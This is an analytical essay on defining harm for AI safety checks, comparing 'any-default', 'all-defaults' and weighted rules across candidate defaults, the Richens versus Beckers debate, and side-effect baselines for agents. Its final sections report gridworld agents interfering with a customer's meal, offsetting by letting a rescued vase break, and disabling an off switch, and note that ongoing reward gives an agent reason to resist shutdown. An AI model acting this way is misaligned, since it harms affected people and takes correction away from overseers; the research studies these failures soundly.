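Adding a default to the set cannot lower the largest harm or raise the smallest. The any-default rule therefore flags the same actions as before or more, and the all-defaults rule flags the same actions or fewer. The weighted rule can flag more actions or fewer. At any given tolerance, the weighted rule flags every action that the all-defaults rule flags, and the any-default rule flags every action that the weighted rule flags, because an average lies between the smallest and largest values.

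Suppose that one default in the set is correct, but nobody knows which. The any-default rule never misses a harmful action, because the largest harm across the set is at least as large as the harm relative to the correct default. But it raises a false alarm when an action looks harmful only relative to mistaken candidates. The all-defaults rule never raises a false alarm, but it misses a harmful action if the action looks harmless relative to even one mistaken candidate. Neither guarantee holds if the correct default is missing from the set.

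Designers have reason to choose candidate defaults carefully under both rules, but the risks differ. A doubtful default makes the AI less useful under the any-default rule, without making it less safe, whereas it reduces safety under the all-defaults rule. There, a single bad default can be enough to let harmful actions pass. For example, if the set includes leaving a dying patient to die, almost any treatment passes, however badly chosen.

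There may also be no correct default to find. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* addresses a similar problem about beliefs, where a set of probability functions, rather than a single one, represents what a person thinks. It treats the set the way supervaluationist philosophers treat a vague word like "bald". On their view, a man is definitely bald if he counts as bald wherever one might reasonably draw the line. Similarly, an action is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every one.

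The same approach sorts actions into those that are harmful relative to every candidate default, those that are harmless relative to every one, and those that are disputed because the verdict depends on the default. Suppose the candidates are no treatment and treatment 1, with zero tolerance. Treatment 2 is then harmful relative to both, and treatment 1 is harmless relative to both. Giving no treatment is disputed, since it is harmful relative to treatment 1 but not relative to itself. The any-default and all-defaults rules agree about the two treatments, but only the any-default rule counts giving no treatment as harmful. Choosing between the rules therefore means choosing whether to favor the agent or the people it might harm in disputed cases.

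### With default utilities, only the ends of the range matter

For default utilities, the any-default and all-defaults rules are much simpler than they look. In the definition of Beckers and colleagues, H1 requires the outcome to fall below the default utility, and H2 requires the action to have caused this outcome rather than a better one. Only H1 involves the default, even when H3 is added for strict harm.

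If H2 fails, the action is harmless relative to every candidate default utility. If H2 holds, the verdict depends only on whether the outcome is below the default. An outcome is below at least one candidate exactly when it is below the highest, so the any-default rule gives the same verdicts as using only the highest candidate. It is below every candidate exactly when it is below the lowest, so the all-defaults rule gives the same verdicts as using only the lowest.

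The result also holds for amounts of harm. Let *u* be the utility of the actual outcome, *u′* the utility of the better outcome that an alternative would have caused, and *d* the default utility. *Quantifying Harm* measures the harm as

max{0, min(d, u′) − u}

and takes the largest value over the alternatives. Raising *d* never lowers this figure, so the highest candidate always gives the largest harm and the lowest candidate the smallest. Averaging over uncertain outcomes doesn't change that.

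In one of the paper's examples, Alice's restaurant bill is $100, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so a $20 tip is worth 0.2. Suppose designers cannot agree whether the default should be no tip, 15% or 20%. Alice has $30 and leaves $10. The harm is zero relative to no tip, 0.05 relative to 15% and 0.10 relative to 20%. With zero tolerance, the any-default rule flags every tip below $20, and the all-defaults rule flags none. Removing the 15% candidate would not change any verdict under either rule.

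The term min(d, u′) keeps unavoidable shortfalls from the default from counting as harm. If Alice has only $5 and no way to get more cash, leaving all of it does no harm, and leaving $1 causes a harm of 0.04 whether the default is 15% or 20%. Beckers and colleagues want this result for medicine too. When surgery can give only temporary relief, a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of being healthy, but it seems wrong to say the operation harmed them.

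If the top of the range is the highest possible utility, H1 no longer rules out harm for any outcome short of the best. Alice, with $30 in her wallet, would then harm the waiter by leaving $29. A single high candidate default is enough to make a failure to benefit count as harm, which the default utility was supposed to prevent.

An agent that minimizes harm can also choose different actions at the two ends of a range. In another case from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery usually cures the patient, for a utility of 1, but sometimes kills, for a utility of 0. A default of 1 suits a patient who finds any departure from normal health unacceptable, while 0.5 suits one who has taken the medication for years and is used to it. Suppose that surgery kills one patient in ten and cures the rest. By the formula, its expected harm is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05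 under either default, because those who die would have had 0.5 on medication. Medication has an expected harm of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 under the default of 1, because surgery would have cured nine in ten, and no harm under the default of 0.5. The agent therefore chooses surgery under the default of 1 and medication under the default of 0.5. The paper's own figures for the default of 1 are 0.5 for medication and 0.1 for surgery, because they measure only the shortfall from the default, but they lead to the same choice.

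Voting among an odd number of default utilities also reduces them to one number, because flagging an action when it is harmful relative to most of them gives the same verdicts as using their median alone. The weighted rule instead averages the amounts of harm, so candidates in the middle affect the result. With equal weights on no tip, 15% and 20%, the $10 tip has a harm of 0.05. Moving the middle candidate from 15% to 5% lowers this to about 0.033.

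Under the any-default or all-defaults rule, one end of the range of default utilities acts as the default. Designers therefore don't need to agree on everything inside the range, but they still have to agree on a single value, at the end where the least conventional opinions lie.

### An interval with a different purpose

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern replace the default utility with an interval from d_h to d_b. An outcome below d_h can be a harm, one above d_b can be a benefit, and anything between them is neither. The interval represents the range of outcomes that people find acceptable, not uncertainty about which default is right. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a gift costing $15 to $20, a $10 gift harms the child, a $30 gift benefits the child, and a $17 gift does neither.

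If the same interval were used as a range of candidate defaults, the any-default rule would flag the $17 gift because it is below the $20 candidate. The all-defaults rule would pass it and flag only gifts below $15, which matches the paper's treatment of harm. A designer who borrowed the interval as a safety margin would therefore get the permissive all-defaults rule, perhaps without meaning to.

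With the interval, benefit minus harm may also no longer equal the difference in expected utility. Richens and colleagues can prove that the two are equal because they measure benefit and harm from the same default. With an interval, replacing a $15 gift with a $20 one adds no benefit and removes no harm, although the child is better off. An agent that considered only harms and benefits would have no reason to prefer the $20 gift. *Quantifying Harm* notes that standard cost-benefit analyses use one default for both, and suggests that this may need rethinking.

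### Default actions have no highest candidate

Candidate default utilities can be ordered from lowest to highest, so one is always the most demanding, but candidate default actions have no such order because different actions help different people. In the treatment example, each pairwise harm in the earlier table comes from a particular group of patients, and we can calculate that group's share of all patients from the three independent traits.

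| Action | Default | Patients who die under the action but would live under the default | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Treatment 1 | not robust and not resistant | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| No treatment | Treatment 2 | not robust and not allergic | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | No treatment | none | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | not robust, resistant and not allergic | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
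| Treatment 2 | No treatment | allergic and robust | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 | allergic, and either robust or not resistant | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

Treatment 2 is the most demanding default for the other two options, but it cannot be the most demanding for itself. Treatment 1 is the most demanding default for treatment 2, so no single default could be used for all three options.

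The candidate set therefore matters more than it does for default utilities. If the candidates are giving no treatment and giving treatment 1, and the tolerance is zero, the any-default rule flags giving no treatment, because of the 0.30, and treatment 2, because it does harm relative to both candidates. It permits treatment 1, which does no harm relative to either candidate, and this agrees with the doctors. If treatment 2 is added as a third candidate, the rule also flags treatment 1, which has a harm of 0.16 relative to treatment 2. No action is then permitted, even though the facts about the patients are the same.

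A positive tolerance doesn't restore the doctors' answer, because no setting permits treatment 1 alone. With all three candidate defaults, the largest harm is 0.40 for no treatment and 0.16 for each treatment. The any-default rule therefore permits nothing if the tolerance is below 0.16, both treatments if it is between 0.16 and 0.40, and every action if it is higher. The least-worst rule also ties the two treatments.

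The weighted rule can separate them. With equal weights on all three candidates, the average harm is 0.233 for no treatment, 0.053 for treatment 1 and 0.087 for treatment 2, so a tolerance of 0.07, for example, permits only treatment 1. This result depends on the weights. If treatment 2 has weight *w* and the other two candidates share the rest equally, treatment 1 has a harm of 0.16*w* and treatment 2 a harm of 0.13(1 − *w*). Treatment 2 therefore has the lower harm when *w* is above about 0.45. A hospital that already used treatment 2 for most patients might well give it that much weight.

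Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the average depends on how finely designers divide the options. If they list "placebo" and "no treatment" separately, although patients fare the same under both, the average harm falls to 0.04 for treatment 1 and rises to 0.09 for treatment 2. Adding duplicates doesn't change the verdicts of the any-default and all-defaults rules. Neither does adding a mixture of existing candidates, such as a default that picks treatment 1 for half of patients and nothing for the rest. Harm relative to a mixture is an average of the harms relative to its parts, so it can't be above the larger or below the smaller.

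Outcomes with more than two levels can make the conflict between default actions worse. In Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, each of the three options gives at least half of patients a worse outcome than one of the others would. If harm is the share of patients who do worse, an any-default rule that includes all three options as candidate defaults flags all three as harmful at any tolerance below one half.

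The endpoint result holds again if harm is the amount by which average utility under the default exceeds average utility under the action. The candidate with the highest average is the most demanding default for every action, and the one with the lowest average is the least demanding. If the agent can take the best candidate action, that action always passes the any-default rule, so the rule never excludes every action. In the treatment example, this version flags the no-treatment option, with a harm of 0.30 relative to either treatment, and passes both treatments, which have the same average.

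But the averages depend on how designers score the outcomes. For the tuberculosis case, Sawant and Stensrud try two scorings that rank the six outcomes in the same order.

| Outcome | First scoring | Second scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 3 | 1 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 4 | 5 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 5 | 8 |
| Cure with side effects | 9 | 9 |
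| Cure without side effects | 10 | 10 |

With the first set of scores, strong antibiotics average 6.0, weak ones 5.0 and no treatment about 4.2. With the second, no treatment averages about 6.7, weak antibiotics 5.8 and strong ones 5.0, reversing the order. The paper reports that suitable scores can produce any order of the three options. Comparing averages removes the conflict among defaults, but the verdict then depends largely on how the scores are chosen.

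Another way to reduce the conflict is to compare each action only with milder ones. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* ranks the available actions in an order that designers fix in advance, for example by severity, with surgery above chemotherapy and chemotherapy above conservative medication. In its main method, the system subtracts a penalty from each action's outcome, equal to a constant times the share of individuals whom the action harms relative to one reference action. A designer could apply the same ordering to a whole candidate set. If treatment 2 ranks as more severe than treatment 1, and both as more severe than no treatment, treatment 1 is compared only with no treatment and passes, while treatment 2 fails. Leaving the patient untreated also passes because there is no milder action to compare it with, so the permitted set can never be empty. The drawback is that a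 doctor who leaves everyone untreated always passes.

### Listed actions pass automatically

No action is harmful relative to itself. With a single default this is easy to work around, because an analyst who wants to know whether a standard drug is harmful can choose a different default.

Under the all-defaults rule, the same fact means that every listed action passes at any tolerance, no matter how it compares with the other candidates. With no treatment and treatment 1 as candidates, the smallest harm for treatment 2 is 0.10, so a rule with zero tolerance flags it. If treatment 2 is added to the set, the rule clears it, although the treatment kills the same patients as before. An operator who wanted approval for an action would only have to argue that the action was a plausible default.

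The any-default rule has no such loophole, because a zero in one comparison cannot cancel a harm in another. Listing an action as a default can only make that rule stricter toward the other actions. The weighted rule lies in between, because the zero counts toward the average and dilutes the harm. If designers leave out each action's comparison with itself and weight the other two equally, the averages rise to 0.35 for no treatment, 0.08 for treatment 1 and 0.13 for treatment 2.

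When the candidates are default utilities, the all-defaults rule also automatically passes any action whose outcome reaches the lowest candidate, even if the agent could easily have done better. But the person's actual well-being has to reach that level, so an action can't pass just by appearing on a list.

### One default at a time, or the best option for each patient

The any-default rule, as defined here, averages the harm over patients for each default, then takes the largest average. For no treatment, the averages are 0.30 and 0.40, so the rule gives 0.40. Another version would compare each patient's outcome with the outcome under the best option for that patient, then average the differences. The table gives both figures, with all three options as candidates.

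| Action | Largest harm against a single default | Harm against the best option for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The second figure is never smaller than the first, because its default can vary from patient to patient. For no treatment, the extra 0.06 consists of patients who are allergic to treatment 2 and would have died on it, but would have survived on treatment 1. For the two treatments, the figures are equal. Anyone who dies on treatment 1 would also have died untreated, so only treatment 2 could have saved them. Anyone who dies on treatment 2 but would have lived untreated would also have lived on treatment 1.

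The two methods set different standards for an agent. A doctor could follow any single default by giving every patient the same treatment, but to give each patient the best option, the doctor would have to know in advance who is robust, resistant or allergic. *Quantifying Harm* also considers every alternative for each patient, but its broader notion of causation and a default utility of 1 lead to harms of 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2.

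When every available action is a candidate default, an action's harm is the average amount by which it falls short of each patient's best option. In the example, 96% of patients would live under at least one of the three options, and the other 4% die whatever the doctor does. An action's harm is therefore 0.96 minus its survival rate: 0.96 − 0.50 = 0.46 for no treatment and 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16 for each treatment. Actions with lower expected utility are always more harmful by this measure, so subtracting harm from expected utility with any positive weight λ leaves the ranking unchanged. Treatments 1 and 2 remain tied however averse to harm the agent is.

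## The dispute over counting the worst comparison

The published debate closest to the any-default rule is between Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues. It began when a member of Beckers's team heard Jonathan Richens give a talk on harm, and the two teams have since answered each other in revised versions of their papers. *Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers and colleagues, compares an action with every alternative and takes the largest harm, capped by a default utility. Richens and colleagues compare the action with a single default action. They reject taking the maximum, although doing so would make their measure independent of the default.

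### Where the two measures differ

In simple cases with one action and one outcome, Richens and colleagues can derive the other team's definition from their own. They fix a person's background factors, calculate the harm relative to each available action and keep the largest figure. The action is harmful if that figure is above zero and the outcome is below the default utility. This is an any-default rule with zero tolerance, in which every available action is a candidate default. It applies to one person at a time and is limited by the cap.

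The teams also disagree about causation. A plain comparison is based only on what would have happened under the alternative. Beckers and colleagues hold other variables at their actual values, which lets them also count pre-emption, where an action does damage that something else would otherwise have done.

Richens and colleagues describe strict harm as essentially their own measure with a maximum and a cut-off added, but this overlooks ties. Beckers and colleagues describe someone who must choose which of two children will live. The two choices are equally bad for the person choosing, so a plain comparison shows no harm. But if the analyst holds fixed that the chosen child lives and then switches the choice to the other child, both children live, so the original choice counts as strict harm.

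The treatment example can separate the two disagreements. The table shows the share of patients harmed when survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default utility is 1.

| Action | Only default is no treatment, plain comparison | Only default is no treatment, pre-emption counted | Best option for each patient, plain comparison | Best option for each patient, pre-emption counted |
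|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 46% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% | 16% | 20% |

The first column of figures follows Richens and colleagues. The last column contains the 16% and 20% that *Quantifying Harm* reports for treatments 1 and 2. The 16% comes entirely from adding alternatives. The 20% comes from pre-emption and would be the same even if the only default were no treatment.

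### Is treatment 1 harmful?

Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 counts as harmful even though no patient does worse on it than with no treatment. People would normally say that treatment 1 is less effective for the 16% of patients whom only treatment 2 would have saved, and would call it harmful only if it were worse than no treatment. Drug trials likewise measure a drug's harms against a control group, not against a group in which every patient gets the ideal drug. Richens and colleagues accept that the largest harm is probably the right measure in some situations. For example, a doctor who could foresee how each patient would respond might be expected to choose the best option every time.

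Their four questions about the treatments show how taking the maximum affects ordinary judgments. The last column gives the largest of the three results from applying their formula with each option as the default.

| What happened | Implied default | Harm relative to that default | Largest harm over the three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient takes treatment 1 and dies | no treatment | 0 | 0.8 |
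| A doctor ignores guidelines requiring treatment 1, and the untreated patient dies | treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A doctor follows guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction | no treatment | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A bystander does nothing, and the patient dies | no treatment | 0 | 0.8 |

The last column is the same throughout because 80% of those who die untreated or on treatment 1 would have lived on treatment 2, and 80% of those who die on treatment 2 would have lived on treatment 1. The maximum is therefore the same for the negligent doctor and the bystander, which is a serious defect in a measure meant to assign responsibility after a death. It matters less for a system that screens actions in advance, because giving no treatment still has a larger expected harm than giving either treatment.

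*Quantifying Harm* replies that, under a single default, the doctor who treats nobody doesn't count as harming anyone, even though one treatment or the other would have saved 46% of the patients.

The charge is fair as a description of the measure, but an agent using the measure wouldn't necessarily leave patients untreated. The agent that Richens and colleagues describe also counts expected utility. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.5 and treatment 1 scores 0.8, so the agent never withholds treatment while treatment 1 is available. If treatment 2, which scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, were the only alternative, the agent would leave patients untreated once λ was above 3. An agent that only minimized harm would have no reason to prefer treatment 1 to doing nothing.

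Both teams think doctors favor treatment 1 because it does less harm, as the conference version of *Quantifying Harm* says explicitly, but they attribute the difference in harm to different patients. Richens and colleagues attribute it to the 10% whom treatment 2 kills and who would have lived untreated. *Quantifying Harm* finds a difference of four percentage points, made up of patients who would have died under all three options. Without pre-emption, the treatments would tie at 16%. Richens and colleagues' explanation seems closer to why a doctor would hesitate over treatment 2, and it needs only one default.

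The debate about personalized medicine affects both teams' figures, since survival rates alone can establish neither the 16% nor the 10%. With the same survival rates, treatment 1's harm relative to the best option could be anything from zero, if the same patients would die on both treatments, to 20%, if no patient would die on both. Sarvet and Stensrud's comparison of averages would remove this part of the dispute, because it counts neither treatment as harmful.

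### The robbed golfer

The default utility is supposed to stop every missed favor from counting as harm. Richens and colleagues test it with a variation on the golf club story. Alice can give Bob her clubs but has no obligation to. She doesn't know that Eve plans to rob Bob, or that Eve would not dare if he were holding a club. Alice keeps the clubs, and Eve robs him.

Suppose that Bob's utility is 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if he has neither clubs nor a robbery, and 1 if he has the clubs and is safe. The default utility must be above 0, since otherwise Eve would do no harm either, and 0.5 is the natural choice. With the formula from *Quantifying Harm*, the two cases are:

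- If Eve is not planning a robbery, Alice's keeping the clubs has a harm of min(0.5, 1) − 0.5 = 0.
- If Eve robs Bob, Alice's keeping the clubs has a harm of min(0.5, 1) − 0 = 0.5.

Eve does as much harm as Alice, 0.5, because Bob would have had 0.5 if Eve had left him alone. The cap therefore excludes a missed favor only when nothing else pushes Bob below the default.

Richens and colleagues regard this as another failure to benefit. Their default is that Alice keeps the clubs, so her harm is zero with or without Eve. Beckers and colleagues deny that their own definition's result is a mistake. They argue that causing Bob to be without clubs is very different from causing him to be robbed. They also treat harm as morally neutral, as when a forest fire harms someone, so saying that Alice harmed Bob does not blame her. In their view, Richens and colleagues mix judgments about harm with judgments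 about blame. Alice's obligations are the same whether or not Eve is waiting, so a default based on obligations cannot distinguish the two cases.

The verdict on Alice depends on whether giving Bob the clubs is a candidate default. The broader notion of causation makes no difference here, because Bob would have escaped the robbery if Alice had given him the clubs. An any-default rule that included giving them would flag Alice even with a plain comparison, and without the cap her harm would be 1.

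The appeal to moral neutrality works better for a definition than for a safety rule. If an agent refuses every harmful action, the definition of harm determines what it may do, whatever its designers think about blame. If harm includes misfortunes that the agent could have prevented, the rule becomes partly a duty to rescue. Some designers would want that when the agent can foresee the danger. If the chance of a robbery is *q*, the expected harm of keeping the clubs is 0.5*q*, so a tolerance of 0.1 would require Alice to give them away only when *q* is above 0.2. But she would then have to give them away even if calling the police would be a smaller sacrifice, unless her list of actions included the call.

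The cap can also hide harm. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Bob has $1, Alice steals from him through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the amount Alice stole. Bob ends up with $1 again, so if the default is $1, Alice counts as having done no harm. To count a theft of $1 in full, the default would have to be at least $2, which is more than Bob ever had, and a larger theft would need a higher default.

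Beckers and colleagues answer that the theft seems harmful only if harm is understood as something close to blame. A plain comparison also fails to count the theft as harmful, since Eve would have given Bob nothing if Alice had not robbed him. Richens and colleagues get the result they want by ignoring the theft's effect on Eve. Adding more candidate actions would not help if the comparison still included that effect.

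### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues use a separate example to challenge the other team's theory of causation. A soldier is drowning in a river while his officer, who has a duty to help if he can, stands on the bank. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

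The soldier would have died either way, so a plain comparison finds that the officer did no harm. The broader notion of causation gives a different answer in three steps:

1. Hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not shoot.
2. Change the officer's action to a rescue attempt, so that the second sharpshooter doesn't shoot either.
3. The soldier now survives, so the officer's decision caused his death.

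If survival is worth 1 and the default utility is 1, the officer counts as causing a harm of 1, even though nothing he could have done would have saved the soldier.

The officer has only two options, so the size of the candidate set makes no difference. Even if the rescue attempt were the only default, the officer's choice would count as harm under the broader notion but not under a plain comparison. The example is therefore no objection to the any-default rule itself. Designers who check many defaults using the formula of Richens and colleagues avoid the objection.

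Beckers and colleagues treat this as a problem for theories of causation in general. They discuss a simpler case in which an officer decides whether two soldiers should shoot someone. One is a spy who will do the opposite of what he is told, so the victim dies either way. It seems natural to say that the officer caused the death if he orders them to shoot, but much less natural if he doesn't. They suggest that the difference might lie in norms about giving orders to shoot, and they set the question aside because it is not specific to harm. That is reasonable in a paper about defining harm, but an AI system that used the definition would still produce the verdict.

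The broader notion is meant to handle pre-emption, which also explains why the figure for treatment 2 is 20% and not 16%. Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it. Most of them (16% of all patients) would have lived on treatment 1. The other 4% are neither robust nor responsive to treatment 1, so they would have died whatever the doctor did. *Quantifying Harm* counts them as harmed too, because the drug killed them before the disease could. If the analyst holds fixed that the disease did not kill them and removes the drug, they survive. This fits the ordinary view that poisoning a dying person is harmful.

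The same method can undo the result. Suppose one of those 4% receives treatment 1 and dies of the disease. Suppose also that treatment 2 has two separate effects in the causal model: it cures the disease in everyone and triggers a fatal reaction in people with the allergy. The patient on treatment 1 had no such reaction. Holding that fact fixed, the analyst finds that treatment 2 would have saved the patient, so treatment 1 caused the death. Its harm rises from 16% to 20%, and the treatments tie again. The reaction plays the same role as the first sharpshooter. The published 16% requires a model in which treatment 2 does not cure the disease in allergic patients, but whether it does so has no effect on who lives or dies under any of the three options.

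Richens and colleagues count pre-emption only along the causal paths they choose, because the same equations can describe cases that call for different verdicts. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking $2. In another, she shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. They judge the theft harmful but not the shooting, so they ignore the larger theft Alice prevented and count the torture she prevented. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeler another way to adjust the result, with no principle for choosing the paths. Their own definition removes that choice by counting harm if it appears under any set of facts held fixed. But this adds a second worst-case rule to the one over alternatives, and the drowning soldier case shows how it can go wrong.

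### The cost of checking every alternative

Richens and colleagues also argue that the other team's definition takes too much computation for most machine learning. The system has to consider every alternative action and, for each one, every set of variables it might hold fixed. With 20 variables there are about a million sets per alternative, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Many models also have continuous variables. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, both the dose and the change in symptoms are continuous, so the alternatives can't all be listed.

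Beckers and colleagues agree that the problem is intractable in general. In an earlier version of their paper, they thought this was unlikely to matter in practice because models used to study harm would have few variables. In the later version, they make this claim about many applications and add that policymakers can simplify a large model before checking it. Their argument is more plausible for a regulator comparing a few policies than for an agent that acts every second in a complicated environment.

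Most of the computation comes from the theory of causation. With plain comparisons, ten defaults take about ten times as much work as one. Continuous actions need not be a problem either. For a family of models that includes the aripiprazole one, Richens and colleagues derive a formula for the expected harm of any dose relative to any default dose, which a system could use to check a range of candidate doses with little computation. Their objection is strong against a search through all possible sets of fixed variables, but much weaker against an any-default rule with a modest list of defaults.

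### Does a default carry approval?

Richens and colleagues respond to the complaint from Beckers and colleagues about the doctor who follows the guidelines. They answer that a default is only a point of comparison. They claim that the default action is not harmful compared with itself, which does not mean that it is harmless. Similarly, a drug has zero effect when a trial compares it with itself, but this does not show that the drug does nothing. An action can also be morally right and still be harmful by their measure. If treatment 1 were unavailable, giving treatment 2 might be right because it saves more patients than no treatment, but it would still have a harm of 0.1 relative to no treatment.

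They also direct the complaint back at the other team's definition, under which no action is harmful if the person ends up at or above the default utility. The repaid theft shows that this is a substantive claim, whereas it is trivial that an action is harmless relative to itself.

Beckers and colleagues then ask what makes a default legitimate, since they see little purpose in having one if any action can serve. They also point out that Richens and colleagues set out to determine whether an agent's action caused harm, but determine only whether it did so relative to a chosen default. Richens and colleagues think the question of whether an action caused harm, like "was the treatment effective?", has no answer without a comparison. They say the comparison is usually clear from context. But an AI system has to work out the context or have its designers supply it.

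The claim that treating an action as a default does not imply approving of it is convincing when the default is used only to measure harm. It is harder to defend when a system uses that measure to decide what to permit, because an action that is the only default always passes. Under the any-default rule, a default action is no longer guaranteed to pass once the set contains other defaults.

The teams argue mainly about whether to use one default or every alternative. A short list of defaults would avoid their main objections in the treatment example. If the only candidates are no treatment and treatment 1, then under the any-default rule, giving treatment 1 is not harmful, but treating nobody is. Likewise, Alice would not count as causing harm if gifts were left off the list. But designers would need a reason to leave out treatment 2. If it became standard care at a hospital, they might have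 to add it, and giving treatment 1 would then count as harmful again.

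## Candidate baselines for agents that act over time

When a doctor picks a treatment, "no treatment" has a fairly clear meaning. A robot or a software agent takes many steps in a world that keeps changing, so "doing nothing" could mean that it never started work or that it pauses now. Researchers who study side effects, the unintended changes an agent causes while doing its task, call the point of comparison a baseline. The three main candidate baselines each have a known failure.

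### A penalty for departing from the baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the usual formula. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. The next state is s_{t+1}, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state at the same time step. The deviation d measures how far apart these two states are, and β sets the weight given to d.

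A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a flag. An agent penalized for irreversible change will walk around a vase when crossing a room, because breaking it would save only a moment, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette, however much somebody wanted it.

### Three baselines and how each fails

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues show what can go wrong when it isn't, using a gridworld (a small simulated world of squares) called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The eaten dish can never return to the belt, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish before the customer does. The paper calls this interference.

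A second candidate is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so every moment it stays intact can count as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, which is called offsetting.

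The stepwise baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did until its latest step and then done nothing. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue later. Comparing only the next moment would miss delayed damage, since a vase dropped from a tall building is still whole a second later. Researchers therefore simulate further ahead, both with and without the latest action, and assume the agent does nothing afterward in either case.

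This still misses some damage that the agent could prevent. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives a penalty for opening the door, because the simulated future includes the broken vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to close the door. With the never-acted baseline, the agent does have a reason to close it, because in that baseline the door stays shut and the vase survives.

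Closing the door is also offsetting, but a desirable kind, which is why the paper recommends the never-acted baseline. To prevent undesirable offsetting, it proposes that designers reward the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that the agent loses the reward if it puts the vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see three problems with this. First, a reward large enough to stop offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore the side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no finished state. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after the task is done has a reason to resist shutdown. They prefer to use a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of the means it used, which it may reverse. They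 have no version of this for tasks without a distinct goal.

The never-acted and stepwise baselines also assume that inaction is safe. On a highway, a car whose software stops steering will probably crash. Lindner and colleagues think this problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's action at every step with doing nothing. The never-acted baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. In a similar example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the imagined crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but they note that it is hard to define such a baseline for every task.

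### Combining the three baselines

The gridworld experiments described below test one baseline at a time. The combined verdicts in this part are calculated from the definitions, and no experiment cited here has tested them.

Suppose a harm check depends only on whether the vase ends up intact or broken if the agent does nothing further. The deviation is 1 if that outcome differs from the vase's condition in the baseline, and 0 otherwise.

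| Choice | Vase ends up | Starting state | Never acted | Nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the vase off the belt | intact | intact | broken | broken |
| Leave it on the belt | broken | intact | broken | broken |
| After the rescue, leave it off | intact | intact | broken | intact |
| After the rescue, put it back | broken | intact | broken | intact |
| Open the door | broken | intact | intact | intact |
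| Walk away from the open door | broken | intact | intact | broken |
| Close the door | intact | intact | intact | broken |

With zero tolerance, the any-default rule flags all seven choices, including the rescue and closing the door, because each result differs from at least one baseline. The all-defaults rule allows everything except opening the door. It allows the agent to put the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. It also allows the agent to walk away from the open door, since the vase would break if the agent paused there.

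This happens whenever there are only two possible results and the baselines disagree, because either result will match one baseline and differ from another. The any-default rule then produces every baseline's false alarms, and the all-defaults rule misses any harm that even one baseline misses.

Opening the door fails under both rules because the vase is intact in all three baselines, so the agent can never leave the house. The mistake is assuming that the agent does nothing after opening the door. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection to current methods, which would judge a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead. If the agent plans to close the door behind it, the vase stays intact and opening the door passes under both rules.

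The any-default rule does better if the deviation counts only losses, so that it equals 1 only when the vase ends up broken and would have been intact in the baseline. The rule then permits the rescue and closing the door, and it flags both putting the vase back and walking away. The all-defaults rule still permits both.

This improvement comes entirely from the starting state. As with default utilities, the most demanding candidate decides the any-default verdict when results can be ranked. In these examples that candidate is the starting state, because the vase is always intact at the start. The rule therefore also fails where the starting state does. If a dish of sushi replaces the vase, the rule forbids the agent from walking past and letting the customer eat, but allows it to take the dish away. The measure does not distinguish a vase worth saving from a meal that somebody wants, because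 that distinction depends on people's values.

A penalty that counts only losses also doesn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because a running agent can do more than one that has been shut down. In a gridworld with an off switch, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the never-acted baseline disabled the switch if their penalty counted only losses in what they could reach or achieve. Agents penalized for any change left the switch alone.

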